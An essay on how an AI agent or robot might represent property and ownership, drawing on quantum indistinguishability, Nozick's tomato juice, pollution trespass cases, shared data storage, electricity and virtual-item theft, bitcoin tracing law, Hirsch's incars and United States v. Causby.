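Smaller particles are even harder to track. Any two electrons have the same mass, charge and amount of spin, so only their states can distinguish them, and in quantum mechanics those states can overlap. This changes how physicists count arrangements. Two marbles can be placed in two boxes in four ways: both in the left box, both in the right, marble A left and B right, or B left and A right. Two identical photons that can each be in one of two states have only three arrangements, because swapping the photons does not produce a new one. Two electrons with two available states have only one arrangement, because they also cannot share a state.

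Philosophers of physics disagree about whether particles such as electrons lack identities or have identities that never make an observable difference. On either view, a robot could not track one electron among others and return it to its owner. It could still count them, so electrons would at best be fungible property, like pounds in a bank account. An agent with the goal of making diamond, a standard example in alignment, faces a related difficulty if its designer defined diamond in terms of carbon atoms and the agent later adopts a physics without atoms.

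A designer could require the robot to leave the guest with the same amount of each substance as before, rather than the same particles. The robot could meet that requirement by grinding up the cup and returning 300 grams of powder.

### A can of juice in the sea

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick questioned John Locke's theory that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. He asked why mixing something you own with something you don't isn't a way of losing what you own. He imagined spilling a can of tomato juice into the sea, after making its molecules radioactive so that he could check that they had spread evenly, and asked whether he would then own the sea or would have wasted his juice.

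Treat the juice as 330 ml of water, which weighs 330 grams. Eighteen grams of water contain about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, so the can holds

330 ÷ 18 × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ molecules.

The oceans contain about 1.3 × 10²¹ litres. Dividing one number by the other leaves roughly 8,500 of Nozick's molecules in every litre of seawater on Earth. (Since the hydrogen moves around, these are strictly 8,500 of his oxygen atoms.)

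If ownership follows particles, a man whose molecules have dispersed through the sea still owns them all. A swimmer who swallows 30 ml of seawater takes about 250 of them, and every ship pushes trillions aside. He doesn't own the sea, because his molecules are a tiny fraction of the more than 3 × 10²⁵ water molecules in each litre. But every litre contains some of his, so nobody may use any of it without his consent, which gives him nearly as much control as owning the sea would.

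Everyone else would have the same veto. The water in Nozick's can of tomato juice came from the same oceans, by way of rain and a tomato field. If somebody poured a drink of the same size into the sea long enough ago for it to mix thoroughly, about 2,800 of that person's molecules are in the can, and Nozick would have needed that person's permission to open it.

Under an object rule, he owned some juice, and once it has dispersed there is no juice left to own. If someone else poured it in, that person may owe him the price of a can. The Roman rule for mixed wine would make him a co-owner of the sea in proportion to what he put in, but even that would entitle him to only 330 ml of seawater. The object rule doesn't specify exactly when the juice ceased to exist. Juice poured into a glass of water is diluted juice, and in a full bath it is arguably dirty water, but no physical threshold separates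 the two.

The two rules also disagree about more ordinary events:

| What happens | Under a particle rule | Under an object rule |
|---|---|---|
| The guest's bicycle leaves traces of rubber on the host's drive | The guest owns the traces, and the host may not sweep them up | The guest owns a slightly worn tyre |
| The guest eats the host's bread without asking | The host owns part of the guest's body | The bread is gone, and the guest owes the host for it |
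| The robot grinds the guest's cup to powder and leaves it on the shelf | The robot has moved some of the guest's atoms, as it does when washing up | The robot has destroyed the cup |
| The robot squashes Ben's horse | The robot has disturbed Ana's clay | The robot has destroyed Ben's horse and left Ana's clay intact |

### Light over the fence

Landowners face the opposite problem of other people's particles coming in. An owner may normally keep others off the land. Described in terms of particles, this right becomes a ban on any particle crossing the boundary without permission.

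The economist David Friedman used this consequence against libertarians such as Ayn Rand and Murray Rothbard. In his essay "Natural Rights + ?", quoted by FEE, he points out that on their view he could not turn on his lights without permission from every landowner who can see them, because anyone who sees the lights is receiving his photons. According to the Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem*, he raises the same problem in *The Machinery of Freedom* about single molecules of carbon dioxide. An ordinary exhaled breath contains about 5 × 10²⁰ of them.

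Friedman also compares firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house with switching on a lamp whose light will reach it. The laser violates the neighbour's rights and the lamp does not, yet physically they differ only in the number and energy of the photons. A lamp that gives off one watt of green light emits nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ photons a second, and a laser of the same colour would emit a billion times as many. Somewhere in between, the light becomes a violation. The philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in Econlib (2014), finds it implausible that natural law alone fixes that point and thinks people need some sort of convention.

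A robot would break the strict rule even if it did nothing, because anything warm gives off infrared light, and some of that light would leave through the window. Since the rule forbids every available act, including switching off, it cannot help the robot choose among them.

People have sued over emissions weaker than a laser beam. The Big Questions' *Bosonic Ka-Ching Theory* (2015) describes how Arthur Firstenberg sought $1.43 million from his neighbour Raphaela Monribot over emissions from her iPhone, WiFi connection, dimmer switches and fluorescent bulbs. He believed, with essentially no scientific support, that they were damaging his health. By 2015 the case had lasted five years.

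The blog post *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard’s Critics Actually Read* (2015) quotes Rothbard's answer to such examples. He refined the idea of an invasion so that crossing a boundary counts only if it also interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. Gene Callahan, whose criticism appears in the same post, asked what had become of the view that value is subjective. Firstenberg, after all, said that the photons interfered with his enjoyment a great deal. If his word is not enough, somebody else has to judge what counts as interference.

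### Where the courts put the threshold

American judges have faced this question with factories, which release particles over other people's land every day. They had two traditional kinds of claim, trespass and nuisance. Trespass protects an owner's exclusive possession of land and traditionally requires no harm, so walking across a lawn is enough. Nuisance protects the use and enjoyment of land, and the owner has to prove substantial harm.

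In *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (Supreme Court of Oregon, 1959), an aluminium plant released about 800 pounds of fluorides a day, some of which settled on the Martins' grazing land. The trial court put the damage at $91,500. The Martins could recover for the whole period of more than four years if this was a trespass, but only for the last two years if it was a nuisance. The company argued that particles too small to see could not break and enter the land.

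The court dismissed this as a "dimensional test, whatever that is". Earlier judges had treated shotgun pellets, drops of molten lead, soot and the spray from a cooling tower as trespass, and the company could not say at what size a thing became too small to trespass. The court held that an intrusion could consist of invisible matter, or even of energy that can be measured only with a physicist's mathematics.

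The court accepted the physicist's description but did not treat every particle that enters a property as a trespass. Throwing a grain of sand or casting diffuse light onto a neighbour's land would not ordinarily be a trespass, because the law ignores trifles. Concentrated light might be, as when an amateur astronomer's lens sets fire to something next door. Purpose could matter as well as quantity. In an earlier case, a drive-in cinema had sued over a neighbour's floodlights and lost. The Oregon judges suggested that it might have won if the neighbour had deliberately aimed the lights at its screen, even though the photons would have been of the same kind. They based these distinctions on the possessor's feeling that other people should not interfere with what he owns. Oregon's approach can cover any harm that instruments can detect, but it gives up a rule that a factory or a robot could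 apply in advance.

In *Borland v. Sanders Lead Co., Inc.* (1979), the Supreme Court of Alabama heard a case about a farm across the road from a plant that recovered lead from old car batteries. The court recognized that treating invisible particles as a trespass might seem to let any landowner sue a passing motorist over exhaust fumes. It therefore required three things when pollution arrives indirectly: an intentional act, a foreseeable invasion of the owner's exclusive possession, and substantial damage to the *res*, the thing itself.

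To apply that last requirement, a court has to consider the land as well as the molecules. A soil sample can show how much lead has arrived, but whether the lead has damaged the land depends partly on what the land is for. The trial judge had ruled against the Borlands partly because their land was worth more as commercial property now that it stood near the plant. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because it would in effect let a company condemn its neighbour's farm. The Borlands owned a farm with cattle and a pecan orchard, and they said the lead had spoiled it for farming.

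The same opinion discusses an Oregon woman's complaint about her son-in-law's obscene gestures and language from the property next door. Light had travelled from his hands to her eyes, and sound from his mouth to her ears, but the Oregon court thought it obvious that neither was a trespass to land. The Alabama judges explained that the harm came from what the gestures and words meant. A model could describe all the photons and air pressure in the scene without representing anything as obscene.

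In *Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining Co* (1985), the Supreme Court of Washington considered arsenic and cadmium that had settled on land four miles from a copper smelter, in amounts that nobody could see, smell or taste. The court held that this could be an intentional trespass, because the company had known since 1905 that the wind sometimes carried its emissions there. But it adopted Alabama's requirement that the landowner prove actual and substantial damage, to avoid lawsuits by "every landowner within a hundred miles of a manufacturing plant". It also distinguished particles that accumulate on land, which can be a trespass, from those that soon disperse, which can only be a nuisance.

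The Bradleys lost the case even though they won the argument about particles. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (1986) that the metals were harmless at the tiny concentrations found in the soil. According to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Bradley v. American Smelting & Ref. Co*, the court found neither trespass nor nuisance, and no actual damage to support the trespass claim.

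The damage test protects factories, and everyone who drives past a farm, from endless claims, but it takes away owners' right to refuse without giving a reason, at least for particles. A company that leaves arsenic in the Bradleys' lawn may not be trespassing, even though a stranger who walks harmlessly across it is. The test can also exclude losses that fall short of physical damage. LexPlug's *West Morgan-East Lawrence Water & Sewer Authority v. 3M Co* summarises a 2016 case about industrial chemicals in a river that supplied drinking water. Under the Alabama rule as LexPlug states it, losing use or value through contamination is not enough without substantial physical damage to the property itself.

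Michigan went the other way. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Adams v. Cleveland-Cliffs Iron Co* (1999), people living near an iron mine complained of blasting and of fine, oily dust that turned the snow grey. A jury awarded 52 of them $599,199 for trespass, and the judges set the award aside. They held that trespass requires the direct intrusion of a physical, tangible object. They conceded that dust particles are strictly speaking tangible, but thought that dust generally becomes part of the surroundings and does not occupy land in any meaningful sense. Noise and vibration could not be a trespass even if they brought down every wall. (The Supreme Court of California's *Wilson v. Interlake Steel Co* (1982) had also refused a trespass claim for noise, though only for noise that did no physical injury to the property.)

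The Michigan judges wanted to protect the right to exclude. They feared that if courts required proof of harm in trespass cases and weighed it against the usefulness of the mine, owners would eventually have to justify keeping anybody out. Under their rule, owners don't have to do this when the intruder is a person or a solid object. But the rule is physically inaccurate, because it treats dust as intangible, and it requires the mine's neighbours to prove that the interference was substantial and unreasonable.

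Michigan's approach may be the easiest of the three to turn into instructions for a household robot: never put objects on the neighbour's land, and take reasonable care with dust, noise and light. But the robot would have to sort intrusions as a person does, and a particle model gives it little help, because dust can weigh more than a solid object. The mine deposited a layer of dust thinner than a sheet of paper each month. Even a layer a tenth as thick as paper, spread over a garden of 500 square metres, contains about five litres of dust and weighs more than a brick.

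## What is owned when a thing is described as data?

Dust and bricks leave one place when they arrive at another, but data usually doesn't. Copying a photograph from a computer leaves the original unchanged, so an agent that only watches for missing things won't notice the copy. If the agent moves the photograph to a new drive and wipes the old drive, it destroys the original, but the owner probably won't mind.

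### One photo in two albums

Suppose Mira and Tom each upload the same photo of their sister's wedding to the same storage service. To save space, the service computes a hash of each file, a short number that depends on every bit in it. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so when the hash of Tom's file matches that of Mira's, the service discards his file and keeps hers. It puts an entry in each person's folder that points to the stored copy, and records that two entries depend on it.

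The Roman rule for mixed wine doesn't fit this arrangement. Two lots of wine add up to a larger quantity that their owners can divide, but here two four-megabyte copies of the photo take up only four megabytes. Neither Mira nor Tom has a half share, because each can still see the whole photo.

Suppose Tom asks the agent that manages the storage to delete the photo. Normally the agent would remove the entry in Tom's folder and lower the count of entries from two to one. The stored copy stays in place, and Mira notices nothing. The service marks the space as free only when the count reaches zero, and even then the bits often remain until something overwrites them. If the agent had deleted the photo without Tom asking, and checked only the stored copy, it would conclude that it had taken nothing from him.

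An agent that took "Tom's file" to mean the stored copy could make a worse mistake. If Tom asked it to delete his file, it would erase the four-megabyte copy, and the entry in Mira's folder would no longer open anything. If it realised that Mira used the same copy, it might instead refuse to delete anything for Tom until she agreed.

Whether somebody has taken Mira's photo depends on what she owns. It could be the stored copy, meaning certain physical marks on a drive. It could be the pattern of bits, wherever copies of it exist. It could also be the pointer in her folder, or a right to see the photo when she asks for it.

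| What happens | If Mira owns the stored copy | If she owns the pattern | If she owns the pointer | If she owns a right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves the photo to a new drive and wipes the old one | She loses it | She loses nothing | She loses nothing | She loses nothing |
| A stranger downloads a duplicate | She loses nothing | She loses control over who may copy it | She loses nothing | She loses nothing |
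| The agent removes the entry from her folder | She loses nothing | She loses nothing | She loses it | She can no longer use it |
| The agent locks her out of her account | She loses nothing | She loses nothing | She loses nothing | She can no longer use it |

The storage company probably owns the drive, the wedding photographer may own the copyright in the picture, and Mira has her folder entry and her agreement with the company. These are different things with different owners, so an agent whose world model kept them apart could respect every owner's claim without having to choose one column.

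Calling Mira's interest a right of access can leave her with less protection against strangers. The Law Commission (2024), which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that property rights in principle bind the whole world, while a contractual right binds only someone who has taken on the duty. If Mira has only a contract with the storage company, an outside agent that removes her entry has broken no promise to her, though laws against hacking may still forbid the removal. A property rule would protect her from strangers only if it treated the entry or the account as something she owns.

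### Stealing electricity and a magic amulet

Courts had to decide whether people could steal something intangible long before digital data existed. The German criminal code defined theft as taking somebody else's movable thing, and in the 1890s the Imperial Court considered whether this covered people who tapped electricity. It held that a thing had to be a physical body and that electricity was not one. The judges also refused to extend the offence by analogy, because people should be able to tell from the code what it punishes. Parliament therefore passed a statute in 1900 that created a separate offence of drawing power through an unauthorised conductor in order to appropriate it. The statute did not declare electricity a thing.

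The Supreme Court of the Netherlands reached the opposite result in 1921, in a case about a dentist who had tampered with his electricity meter. The Dutch code punished the theft of a "good", and the court held that electricity was one because people can produce it, control it, pass it on and put a price on it. This test doesn't depend on what electricity is made of. In a cable carrying alternating current, the electrons move back and forth over a tiny distance, so a person who steals power keeps almost none of the supplier's electrons.

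An agent with a closed list of things that people can own would be in the German court's position, and would treat any new kind of valuable as free to take until a designer added it to the list. The German judges had a good reason for restraint because they were deciding whether to punish people, but that reason doesn't apply to a designer choosing a rule for a robot. A robot that wrongly leaves something alone is usually less of a problem than one that wrongly takes it, so the Dutch test seems the better starting point.

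In 1996 the same court limited the Dutch test, holding that computer data was not a good because the person who has it does not lose it when someone else acquires it. On this view, a stranger who copies Mira's photo does not steal it, though he may commit some other wrong.

In 2012 the court applied this distinction to RuneScape, an online game. Two boys had beaten a third and threatened him with a knife until he logged in, then transferred a virtual amulet and mask out of his account. One of them argued on appeal that the items were only data and belonged to the game's publisher anyway. The court upheld the conviction for theft because the victim had spent time and effort acquiring the items, they had real value for him and for the robbers, and he had lost exclusive control of them. It saw no reason why something that consists of data could not also be a good.

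This could happen without anything leaving the publisher's computers. A transfer in such a game can be just a change to the field that records which player has an item, and the field changes in the same way whether the player was robbed or gave a present. The publisher could also presumably create a thousand more amulets by adding records. The amulet was exclusive only because the software stopped players from copying it and the publisher kept that restriction in place. These limits would not bind an agent with full access to the database, so it would have to learn from the rules of the game that players treat each amulet as a single object.

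### When a signal counts as touching

Some American judges tried to apply the older law about touching other people's belongings to electronic signals. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), teenagers had used a computer to search automatically for codes that would let them make long-distance calls at a phone company's expense. A California appeal court held that the signals were tangible enough for trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with movable property. It reasoned, partly from cases about drifting dust and the metals from the Washington smelter, that if particles too small to see could amount to a trespass, electronic signals could too.

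This reasoning covers almost everything people do on a network, since every email sends signals into somebody else's machine. The Supreme Court of California limited it in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. The emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down. The court held, by four votes to three, that trespass requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system or its working. Intel had lost some of its employees' time, but that loss came from the content of the messages. In *Thrifty-Tel*, by contrast, the automated searches had overloaded the phone system.

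The harm test suits an agent that has to send messages and read web pages all day, but it protects the machine rather than the data on it. Erasing Mira's photo would not slow the storage company's computers. *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, a textbook quoted by the English High Court in *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li* (2026), suggests a way to cover such a case: altering or erasing data should count as trespass because it physically changes the disk. The textbook treats merely reading data as a harder case, and suggests a defence for search engines and other programs that stay within generally accepted practice.

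Even on that view, the trespass would be to the storage company's disk. Mira doesn't own the disk, so she would need a different claim.

### A bitcoin payment, step by step

Digital tokens such as Bitcoin avoid the problem of copying by design, because a person who pays with one can't keep it. But it is less clear whether the recipient gets the same thing the payer had.

Thousands of computers keep matching copies of Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain. It contains transactions and their outputs, but no coins. An output is an amount and a condition for spending it, usually a digital signature made with a particular private key. Suppose Priya can spend an output of 1.0 bitcoin and wants to pay Leo 0.3.

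Her software writes a transaction that refers to the output of 1.0 by naming the earlier transaction that created it. The system does not allow her to spend only part of an output, so the new transaction must use up all of it. It creates an output of 0.3 that Leo's key can unlock and another of 0.7, her change, that a key of her own can unlock. (In practice the change is slightly less than 0.7, because she also pays a fee.) Priya's software signs the transaction and sends it out. Other computers check that the signature is valid, that nobody has already spent the 1.0, and that the new outputs don't add up to more than the old one. Once the transaction is in the ledger, they remove the 1.0 from their lists of unspent outputs and add the 0.3 and the 0.7:

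1.0 → 0.3 + 0.7

No item in the ledger has moved from Priya to Leo. If what people own are outputs, her old bitcoin has ceased to exist, and she and Leo each own a new output. Most people would instead say that Leo has part of her old bitcoin and that she has kept the rest. They would also say that she keeps the same savings when she moves them from one of her own addresses to another.

Cooley's *Law Commission Publishes Final Report on Digital Assets* reports two accounts of transfer that correspond to these two descriptions. In the "extinction/creation" account, a transfer ends one thing and creates another, while in the "persistent thing" account, the same thing continues under a new holder. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View*, the Law Commission preferred extinction/creation when it consulted the public but found no single correct answer in its final report of 2023.

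Lawyers can often settle a dispute without choosing between the two accounts. If a thief sends Priya's bitcoin to himself, she can claim either her old property in his hands or the new property he got by destroying hers. The Law Commission (2023) also discusses an innocent acquisition rule, under which someone who acquires a token innocently can get good title from a person who had no right to transfer it. Under such a rule, an honest buyer could keep the token on either account.

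An agent needs a more definite answer, because it has to keep its record of who owns what up to date as the ledger changes. If it tied ownership to particular outputs, it would lose track of Priya's property at her first payment. It would have to link the old output to the new ones, which is easy when a transaction has one input but not when it has several. Suppose a thief combines a stolen output of 1.0 with a legitimate one of 1.0 and creates outputs of 0.5 and 1.5. The transaction doesn't record which input paid for which output, so the 0.5 could be entirely stolen, entirely legitimate or any mixture of the two.

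### A third kind of property

English courts also had to decide whether a token is the kind of thing that people can own. In 1885 Lord Justice Fry said that all personal things are either "in possession" or "in action", with no third category. A thing in possession is a physical object, such as a car, and a thing in action is a right that its holder can enforce in court, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, because nobody can pick it up and nobody owes it to its holder.

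The Law Commission concluded that judges had already begun to recognise a third category of personal property and recommended a short statute to confirm it. The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025, allows a thing to be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither of the traditional categories. The Act expressly includes digital and electronic things but does not list or define them. Unlike Germany's statute of 1900, which dealt with one new thing, it leaves the courts to decide which things qualify.

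Toomey complained that the bundle theory gives judges no guidance on what can be property, and could make a similar complaint about the Act. The Act's supporters can point to the Commission's work on control. A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets* describes control as the ability to use a token and to give others access or exclude them. The Dutch judges looked for something close to this in the amulet case.

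A person can still control a bitcoin without owning it, and the ledger may not reliably show who controls it or who owns it. If Priya sells Leo a device that holds her private key and keeps no copy, he can now spend the bitcoin, although the ledger has not changed. If a hacker instead moves Priya's bitcoin to his own address, the ledger changes but Priya still has the better claim. The Law Commission therefore treats title as relative. A person who gets control through a void transaction has good title against everyone except the person who lost control. The Commission also notes that several people can share control, for instance when a payment requires more than one signature.

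An agent that treated the ledger as a register of owners would get both of these cases wrong. It might help the hacker spend the bitcoin because his signature was valid.

### Which tokens did the thief send?

Thieves usually mix stolen tokens with other people's, and a court then has to decide where the victim's property went. Stewarts' *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges* explains that English lawyers distinguish following, which means pursuing the same asset as it passes from one person to another, from tracing, which means identifying a new asset as the substitute for the old one. The choice between them depends on whether the original asset persists, the question the Commission left open.

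Fabrizio D'Aloia said that fraudsters had tricked him into transferring cryptocurrency worth about £2.5 million. *Tracing Things* (Castle and Yang, 2024) reports that part of this ended up, after several transfers, as 400,000 USDT in a wallet at the exchange Bitkub. USDT, or Tether, is a token that its issuer tries to keep worth one US dollar. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the High Court judge held that the common law does not allow tracing through a mixed fund, although equity, a separate body of English rules, does. Since he also held that USDT is property but not a thing in action, D'Aloia could in principle follow it into a mixture.

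He lost anyway, because his evidence did not show that his tokens had reached the wallet. This is hard to prove. If a wallet holds 60 tokens from honest sources, 40 stolen tokens arrive, and the holder then sends 50 to somebody else, it is unclear how many of the 50 are stolen.

- If the first tokens to arrive are the first to leave, none are, because all 50 come from the original 60.
- If the last to arrive are the first to leave, 40 are.
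- If every payment contains the same proportion as the wallet, 20 are.

Examining the tokens more closely won't show which answer is right, because the wallet just held a single balance of 100. The methods are conventions that favour different people. Kingsley Napley (2025) quotes a criticism of an expert who traced one victim's money into the largest sums at each stage, ignoring other victims whose money was in the same wallets. The critic accepted that first-in-first-out is arbitrary, but pointed out that it is equally arbitrary for everybody.

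Judges have continued to see different tracing methods in 2026. In the High Court case *Wilden v Person Unknown* (2026), the claimant relied on last-in-first-out. According to Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders*, his investigators traced all of his bitcoin through wallets in which the fraudsters had pooled it. More bitcoin than he had lost then moved on to an exchange, so the investigators limited his share to the 32.4572826 bitcoin he had transferred. In the example above, the same method would assign all 40 stolen tokens to the payment.

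Another 2026 ruling, *Smithers and Usanova v Persons Unknown*, made the remedy depend on how each token's software keeps its records. Two victims of a fake trading platform had lost about £10.5 million in several cryptocurrencies. Cadbury reports in *Served on the blockchain* that the court accepted expert evidence that each Bitcoin output stays distinct until somebody spends it, rather than merging into one balance. The court found that the bitcoin at the receiving addresses was the same property that the fraudsters had taken, and ordered its return. It treated Ethereum and USD Coin, another dollar token, as fungible and awarded money for them instead.

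Ethereum does keep records differently from Bitcoin. It stores a balance for each account, so a payment of 3 from an account with 10 subtracts 3 from that balance and adds 3 to another. But the expert evidence, as Cadbury describes it, shows only that a Bitcoin output keeps its identity while nobody spends it. If the fraudsters moved the bitcoin even once after receiving it, the final outputs were not the ones they had first received. The court needed something like the persistent-thing account to call them the same property. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *D'Aloia*, where the judge thought that a victim could in principle follow a dollar token through a mixture.

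The victims probably thought of both their bitcoin and their ether as money in an account. Whether they could get the same thing back depended on a software design choice they may never have heard of. Their concept of what they owned did not include the answer, so an agent could not find it by modelling that concept more accurately.

Many people who say they have bitcoin do not hold any keys. Reed Smith describes how exchange customers receive credits on an internal ledger in return for the tokens they deposit. These credits are closer to Mira's folder entry or her right of access than to an output on the blockchain. This arrangement can produce rival claims to the same tokens. In an earlier case, a court ordered the exchange Huobi to hand over about 89 bitcoin to a fraud victim named Jones. CMS's *Jones v Persons Unknown* describes how another exchange, Kyrrex, then asked the court to set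 the judgment aside and have the bitcoin returned.

### Copying the key

In *Yuen*, the High Court had to decide what protection the new kind of property gets. Ping Fai Yuen owned more than 2,323 bitcoin, which has been worth between £160 million and £180 million during the case. He kept the private key on an offline device, but anyone who knew his seed phrase, a list of 24 random words, could recreate the key elsewhere. He alleges that his estranged wife secretly recorded him to learn the phrase and then transferred the bitcoin. She denies any involvement.

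Yuen sued for conversion, the English civil wrong of dealing with somebody's goods in a way that denies their ownership. Both sides agreed that bitcoin is property, but Mr Justice Cotter struck out the claim in March 2026 because he was bound by the majority decision in *OBG v Allan* (2007), in which the House of Lords held that conversion applies only to tangible things. He let Yuen continue with other claims, including one for the return of the bitcoin, and remarked that it would offend the common understanding of property rights if a victim of such a theft could recover nothing. Lady Hale, who dissented in *OBG*, argued that once the law recognises something as property it should provide a property remedy for it. Courts in New York, Canada and New Zealand have extended conversion to electronic data or digital files.

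Yuen also claimed trespass to goods. As the judge understood the allegation, the wife had copied the key and used it to alter the blockchain. She had not needed to touch the device and had changed no data on it. The judge could not see how this could be a trespass to the device, but gave Yuen seven days to apply to restate the claim.

Immediately after the alleged copying, and before any transfer, Yuen still had his device, his 24 words and all his bitcoin. By the Dutch test of 1996, nobody had taken anything from him, yet somebody else could now empty his account at any time. A robot that photographs a study to plan its cleaning could accidentally gain the same power if the words were on a slip of paper on the desk. To protect the owner, the robot would have to recognize that a picture of those words is different from a picture of a shopping list, which it could not learn from data about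 where the copies are.

The rule that began this discussion forbids damage as well as taking, but English law has a gap in its protection against damage to tokens. A person can "burn" tokens by sending them to an address for which nobody has the key. The victim cannot ask for them back, and cannot easily sue for unjust enrichment because nobody has gained. The Law Commission thought courts could fill the gap with a new civil wrong modelled on conversion, and Mr Justice Cotter left that possibility open. An agent that burned its owner's bitcoin by mistake might not discover the loss by checking the ledger, which would still list the full amount as unspent.

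## What if an AI uses concepts that people lack?

An agent that tracks molecules or files still works with things people know about, even if they don't usually think of their cups that way. Another agent might group things in ways that match no human concept. The philosopher Eli Hirsch invented an example of such a grouping, the "incar".

### A car that cannot leave the garage

An incar looks exactly like a car parked in a garage, but it cannot exist outside the garage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011), as the driver backs out, the incar shrinks to the part of the car that is still inside, and it ceases to exist once the whole car is out. Korman, in *Strange Kinds, Familiar Kinds, and the Charge of Arbitrariness*, adds an "outcar", which begins to exist at the threshold and grows as the incar shrinks.

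Suppose Helen's car is four metres long and a parking robot backs it out of the garage at one metre a second. People see one car moving for four seconds. A robot that tracks incars and outcars starts with a four-metre incar. After one second there are three metres of incar and one of outcar, and after four seconds there is only an outcar. The robot can predict what a camera in the driveway will record as well as we can, but by its own count it has destroyed an object, the incar.

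If Helen has told this robot that the thing in the garage is hers, and the property rule covers incars, the robot should never take the car out. For the robot, driving the car to work and crushing it are the same loss, because each ends the incar. Once the car is in the street, the rule no longer protects it, because Helen never claimed the outcar that just appeared there.

According to the doctrine of plenitude, there is an object for nearly every set of persistence conditions that the physical facts allow. One such object is an incar, which sits exactly where Helen's car does while the car is in a garage and ceases to exist when the car leaves. If anyone owns the incar, it is presumably Helen. But then a valet who fetched her car would destroy one of her possessions, and no court would award damages for that. A believer in plenitude could reply that Helen owns the car and none of the other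 objects in the same place, but somebody would still have to tell the robot which of them is the car.

Korman's defence of common sense rules out incars but allows "incar\*s", which are simply cars inside garages. Being an incar\* is a phase, like being a toddler, and a toddler doesn't cease to exist by growing up. Helen owns an incar\* every night and drives it away each morning without losing anything. A true incar would cease to exist without any intrinsic change in its matter, which Korman takes to be an important difference from ordinary objects. The philosopher John Hawthorne thought that anyone who believes in islands should believe in incars too, apparently because islands cease to exist when water covers them. Korman replies that an island still exists under the water at high tide.

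If a designer used this difference to screen out alien objects, the test would work for cars and cups but fail for much of what people own. When an owner merges two adjoining plots in a land register, two parcels cease to exist and a third begins, though the soil has not changed. Under the strict Roman rule, a field ceased to exist when a river moved its bed onto it. Korman does not discuss property and could answer that parcels are legal constructions rather than material objects, but a robot has to respect both.

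### How to say "green" without a word for it

Hirsch (2005) argues that many arguments about which physical objects exist are merely verbal. *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* begins with an acquaintance of his who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community talked like her, it would be sensible to interpret their word "cup" as covering glasses, and both they and we would be speaking the truth in our own languages. By the same reasoning, a robot that reports the end of an incar is not mistaken about what happened in the garage.

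A verbal difference can still decide who gets what. If a woman leaves "my cups" to her son and everything else to her daughter, who gets the glasses depends on whose language the will is in. Hirsch thinks we should resolve verbal disputes by appealing to ordinary language. That suits wills and property rules, because ordinary speakers wrote them, but the robot then has to translate ordinary language into its own.

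With some alien vocabularies this is easy. *Practically Strange* (1996), a review of one of Hirsch's books, describes a language that he invented with no word for green things and none for circular things. It has three other words:

- "gricular" applies to anything that is green or circular
- "grincular" applies to anything that is green or not circular
- "ngricular" applies to anything that is circular or not green

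Anything gricular is green or circular, and anything grincular is green or not circular, so anything that is both must be green. Similarly, anything that is both gricular and ngricular must be circular. The language can therefore describe the same facts as English, though its speakers need more words to say that something is green.

Incars are alien in the same mild way. The robot can define a car as whatever an incar and its outcar together make up, and can treat the end of an incar as harmless if an outcar takes over its matter at the threshold. The rule becomes longer but protects the same thing. This method fails if no combination of the robot's concepts yields the human one, or if the human concept never covered the case.

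### Flatland gets a third dimension

In 2015 Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what happens to an agent's values when its concepts gain a dimension. Following the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, he treats a concept as a region in a space whose axes are qualities such as weight, brightness or height. "Blue", for example, is a region in the space of hue, saturation and brightness. An agent that learns a new quality adds an axis to its space, but its old concepts don't specify how far they extend along that axis.

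Sotala's example is Flatland, a two-dimensional world in which a rectangle marks out forbidden ground. Give the rectangle sides of 30 and 20 metres, so that a point (x, y) is forbidden when

0 ≤ x ≤ 30 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 20.

The inhabitants then discover height, z. The forbidden region could be a column with no top or bottom, a box with a roof at z = 3, or a flat sheet at z = 0 that anyone may step over. The inhabitants have only ever been at z = 0, where all three versions agree, so no number of past examples can show which version they meant.

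A common law maxim extended the walls straight up: whoever owns the soil owns everything up to the heavens. This seems natural but has odd results on a round planet. Vertical lines spread apart as they rise, so the column above a plot 100 metres wide on the equator is about six kilometres wide at the distance of the Moon. As the Earth turned, the landowner would own any point on the Moon that passed directly overhead, but only for about a fifth of a second.

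### Bombers over a chicken farm

Sotala's historical example is the aeroplane. Landowners already had some experience with height from roofs and trees, but who owned the air far above them had mattered little because nobody could do much there.

Thomas and Tinie Causby kept chickens on 2.8 acres near Greensboro, North Carolina, which they had bought in 1934. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?* recounts that the United States leased the small airfield next door as an airbase during the Second World War. Four-engine bombers and other planes then flew over day and night, some as low as 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house. The flights ended the chicken farm and kept the Causbys awake. They sued, arguing that the government had taken their property, for which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation.

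In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the government argued that landowners do not own air they have not occupied, for instance by building in it, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw. Under the old maxim, they owned all the air above their land. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for a five-to-two majority, rejected both views. If ownership had no upper limit, every transcontinental flight would involve countless trespasses. But owners who controlled none of the air could not make full use of the ground. Douglas concluded that landowners own at least as much of the space above the ground as they can occupy or use in connection with the land, whether or not they have built anything there.

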